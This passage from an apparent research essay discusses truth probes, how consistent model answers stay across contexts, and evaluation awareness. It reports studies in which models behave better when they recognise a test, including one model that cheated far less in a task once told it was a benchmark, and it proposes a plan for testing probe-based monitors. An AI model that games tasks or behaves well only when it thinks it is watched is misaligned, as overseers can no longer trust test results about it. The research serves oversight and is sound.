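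If accuracy falls from 90 to 50 percent on one question and rises from 50 to 90 percent on another, average accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 40 points. When the only outcomes are "right" and "wrong", the absolute difference equals the total variation distance used in the definition of consistency. The measure is lenient because the researchers averaged over ten random texts before taking the difference, so effects in opposite directions could cancel.

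The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The last column gives the average fall in accuracy for the 10% of questions where it fell most. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Fall in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
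| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

These figures already allow for chance. If a model has an 80 percent chance of answering a question correctly in both conditions, and researchers sample 20 answers in each, the measured rates will still differ by about 10 points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance difference by resampling answers given without any added text, and subtracted it.

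Different models were unstable on different questions. The changes on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 across pairs of models, so knowing which questions are fragile for one model doesn't help predict which are fragile for another. A model's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not whether it would rise or fall. Instability tended to grow with the length of the added text, and more reasoning partly reduced it.

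The definition of consistency requires a small difference for every context, so the worst tenth is a more direct test of it than the average. Likewise, a probe's accuracy over a whole dataset is a less direct test than its readings on individual questions, which can flip while the accuracy stays constant. Zhang and colleagues measured only answers, so it is unknown whether a truth probe's readings would flip on the questions where the answers flipped.

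### From tests to deployment

Nearly everything researchers know about readings and answers comes from tests, and a test is also a context. A model that can recognise tests may behave consistently across all of them and differently everywhere else. Researchers usually call this ability evaluation awareness, and several groups have looked for an internal representation of it.

Studies of this kind train a probe to distinguish prompts that look like tests from prompts that look like real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that such a probe generalised well even with simple training data, and that it classified current deception tests as artificial. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) extended the search to 35 open-weight models from seven families. In the median model, the best layer for the probe was 46 percent of the way through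 the network. The highest AUROC, 0.86, came from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. This suggests that a model needs little ability to detect much of the distinction, which may depend largely on the prompts' wording.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on pairs of prompts that differed only in the terms indicating a test or real use, with style and content matched to control for wording. The best probes had AUROCs above 0.7 in all six models. The paper argues that surface features are therefore unlikely to dominate the probes' direction. However, the swapped terms are themselves a surface feature. A text-only classifier trained on the same pairs would show how well those terms alone can account for the scores.

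The paper's other results illustrate the premise that the representation drives behaviour. Steering along the probe's direction changed how often several of the models, but not all, made remarks such as "this looks like a test". A low rate of such remarks does not show that the representation is absent, because a model could represent the difference between tests and real use but rarely mention it.

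If a developer suspects that awareness of a test is improving a model's behaviour, they can suppress the model's representation of that awareness and run the test again. Anthropic has done this with steering on Claude Sonnet, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites the work as a case in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods. If bad behaviour increases, awareness may have been holding it back, or the steering may have damaged the model, so the experiment needs a comparison with random directions of the same strength. If behaviour stays the same, the steering may have been too weak. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that only strong steering spread over several layers changed behaviour in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, so a null result from steering one layer is weak evidence that awareness has no effect.

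Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report published with the model in November 2026, states how often internal readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the readings showed this connection. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, this doesn't show what the model would have chosen if it hadn't recognised the test. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might take risks because it believes the consequences aren't real.

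*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect on behaviour directly in a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The test environment offered an obvious way to cheat on a task. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the prompt reduced cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but only from 57 to 53 percent in the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers one environment. But Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so by the developer's own standard the added line should not matter. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of peralice's other test environments, while its rate of lying and overclaiming seemed similar to that of Opus 5.5, so an overseer who looked only at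 obvious traps would have overestimated the improvement.

Training can produce the same gap between tests and use. The research round-up *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* reports that training a model on scenarios similar to a blackmail test suppressed blackmail in that test without reducing misalignment in separate audits. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, at an earlier stage of training, documents portraying misaligned AI made a model less aligned in settings close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and it did not carry over to realistic chat and agent tests. Training on documents about aligned AI gave similar scores on those tests. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic similarly reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that efforts to shape Claude's character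 often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A probe fitted inside such a narrow context could measure the trained character steadily and accurately without being informative about the rest of the model's use. The obvious remedy is to test on real conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests. Lindsey argues that internal monitoring is also becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

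### A test plan

The chakras conversation can illustrate how to combine these measurements. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether Gemma 3 27B still answers factually after playing a mystic, and whether a truth probe could detect a failure. Before measuring anything, the overseer decides that a sincere factual question should get the same answer in all five contexts.

| Text before the question | Purpose |
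|---|---|
| None | Baseline, run twice to measure chance variation |
| The chakras conversation | The change under test |
| A gardening conversation of the same length | Separates length from content |
| A one-line instruction to play a mystic | Separates the role from a history of playing it |
| The chakras conversation, then a message that ends the role play and asks for plain facts | Shows whether answers and readings return |

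The overseer writes 100 questions about chakras and 100 general control questions, each in two forms with opposite correct answers. A few further questions, such as whether the user has mentioned chakras, have correct answers that depend on the context, so they help detect a model that looks consistent only because it ignores the conversation. The overseer samples 20 answers to each of the 400 main questions in each of five contexts and in the second baseline, for a total of 48,000 short answers.

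The overseer then trains one probe on half of the questions with no conversation and freezes it. In each new context, the overseer also refits a probe on the same half. Both forms of a question stay in the same half, so no probe is tested on a reworded copy of its training data. The overseer scores every probe on the other half, once against the facts and once against the model's own answers. A text-only classifier given the same conversations, questions and answers shows what score wording alone could produce. Finally, the overseer steers the model along the frozen probe's direction in each context, both positively and negatively and at several strengths, and compares the effect with that of random directions of the same length.

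If the general questions stay stable and the text-only classifier performs at chance, the main patterns on the chakras questions have these interpretations.

| Frozen probe, against the facts | Refitted probe | Steering | Answers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Works | Same effect | Steady | The reading and the policy are both consistent across these contexts |
| Steady | Works | Reversed | Flipped | The fact survives, but another factor reverses how the model uses it |
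| Steady | Works | No effect | Flipped | The model does not rely on this direction for its answers |
| Flipped | Works | Any | Flipped | The probe follows the answer or the role, or the model treats other things as true |
| Flipped | Works | Any | Steady | The encoding changed and later layers adjusted, so the monitor fails although the policy holds |
| Near chance | Fails | No effect | Steady | The model keeps the information in a form or place that the probe misses |

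The controls can overturn each of these interpretations. If the answers to the general questions flip too, the conversation has reversed the model's answers across the board. If the gardening conversation has the same effect as the mystical one, the cause is length. If the text-only classifier fails in the same way as the frozen probe, a surface cue is enough to explain the failure. If steering along random directions works as well as steering along the chosen one, the steering is probably just disrupting the model. If the answers recover when the user ends the role play, the model was probably playing a role. If they stay wrong, its belief may have changed, or the user's message may have failed to end the role.

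A refitted probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with the accuracy of reversing the model's answers. In an invented example, Gemma gets 78 percent of the chakras questions right with no conversation and 6 percent after it, and the refitted probe then identifies the true answer 93 percent of the time. A probe that detected only which answer Gemma was about to give, and picked the other one, would be right 94 percent of the time, so the refitted probe's success is no evidence of a separate representation of truth.

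The overseer can rule this out by training one linear probe on both contexts together. Always picking Gemma's answer would be correct 78 percent of the time without the conversation and 6 percent with it, an average of 42 percent. Always picking the opposite answer would be correct 22 and 94 percent of the time, an average of 58 percent. A joint probe that scores 90 percent in both contexts must be using something other than Gemma's answer. The probe might still combine two unrelated directions, one for each context, so the overseer also tests it, without retraining, on a context it was not trained on, the one-line instruction to play a mystic. If the probe works there too, it is a better candidate for a monitor than the original probe. If it fails, the overseer has no general way to read truth from this model's activations and has to check the model's answers against outside sources.
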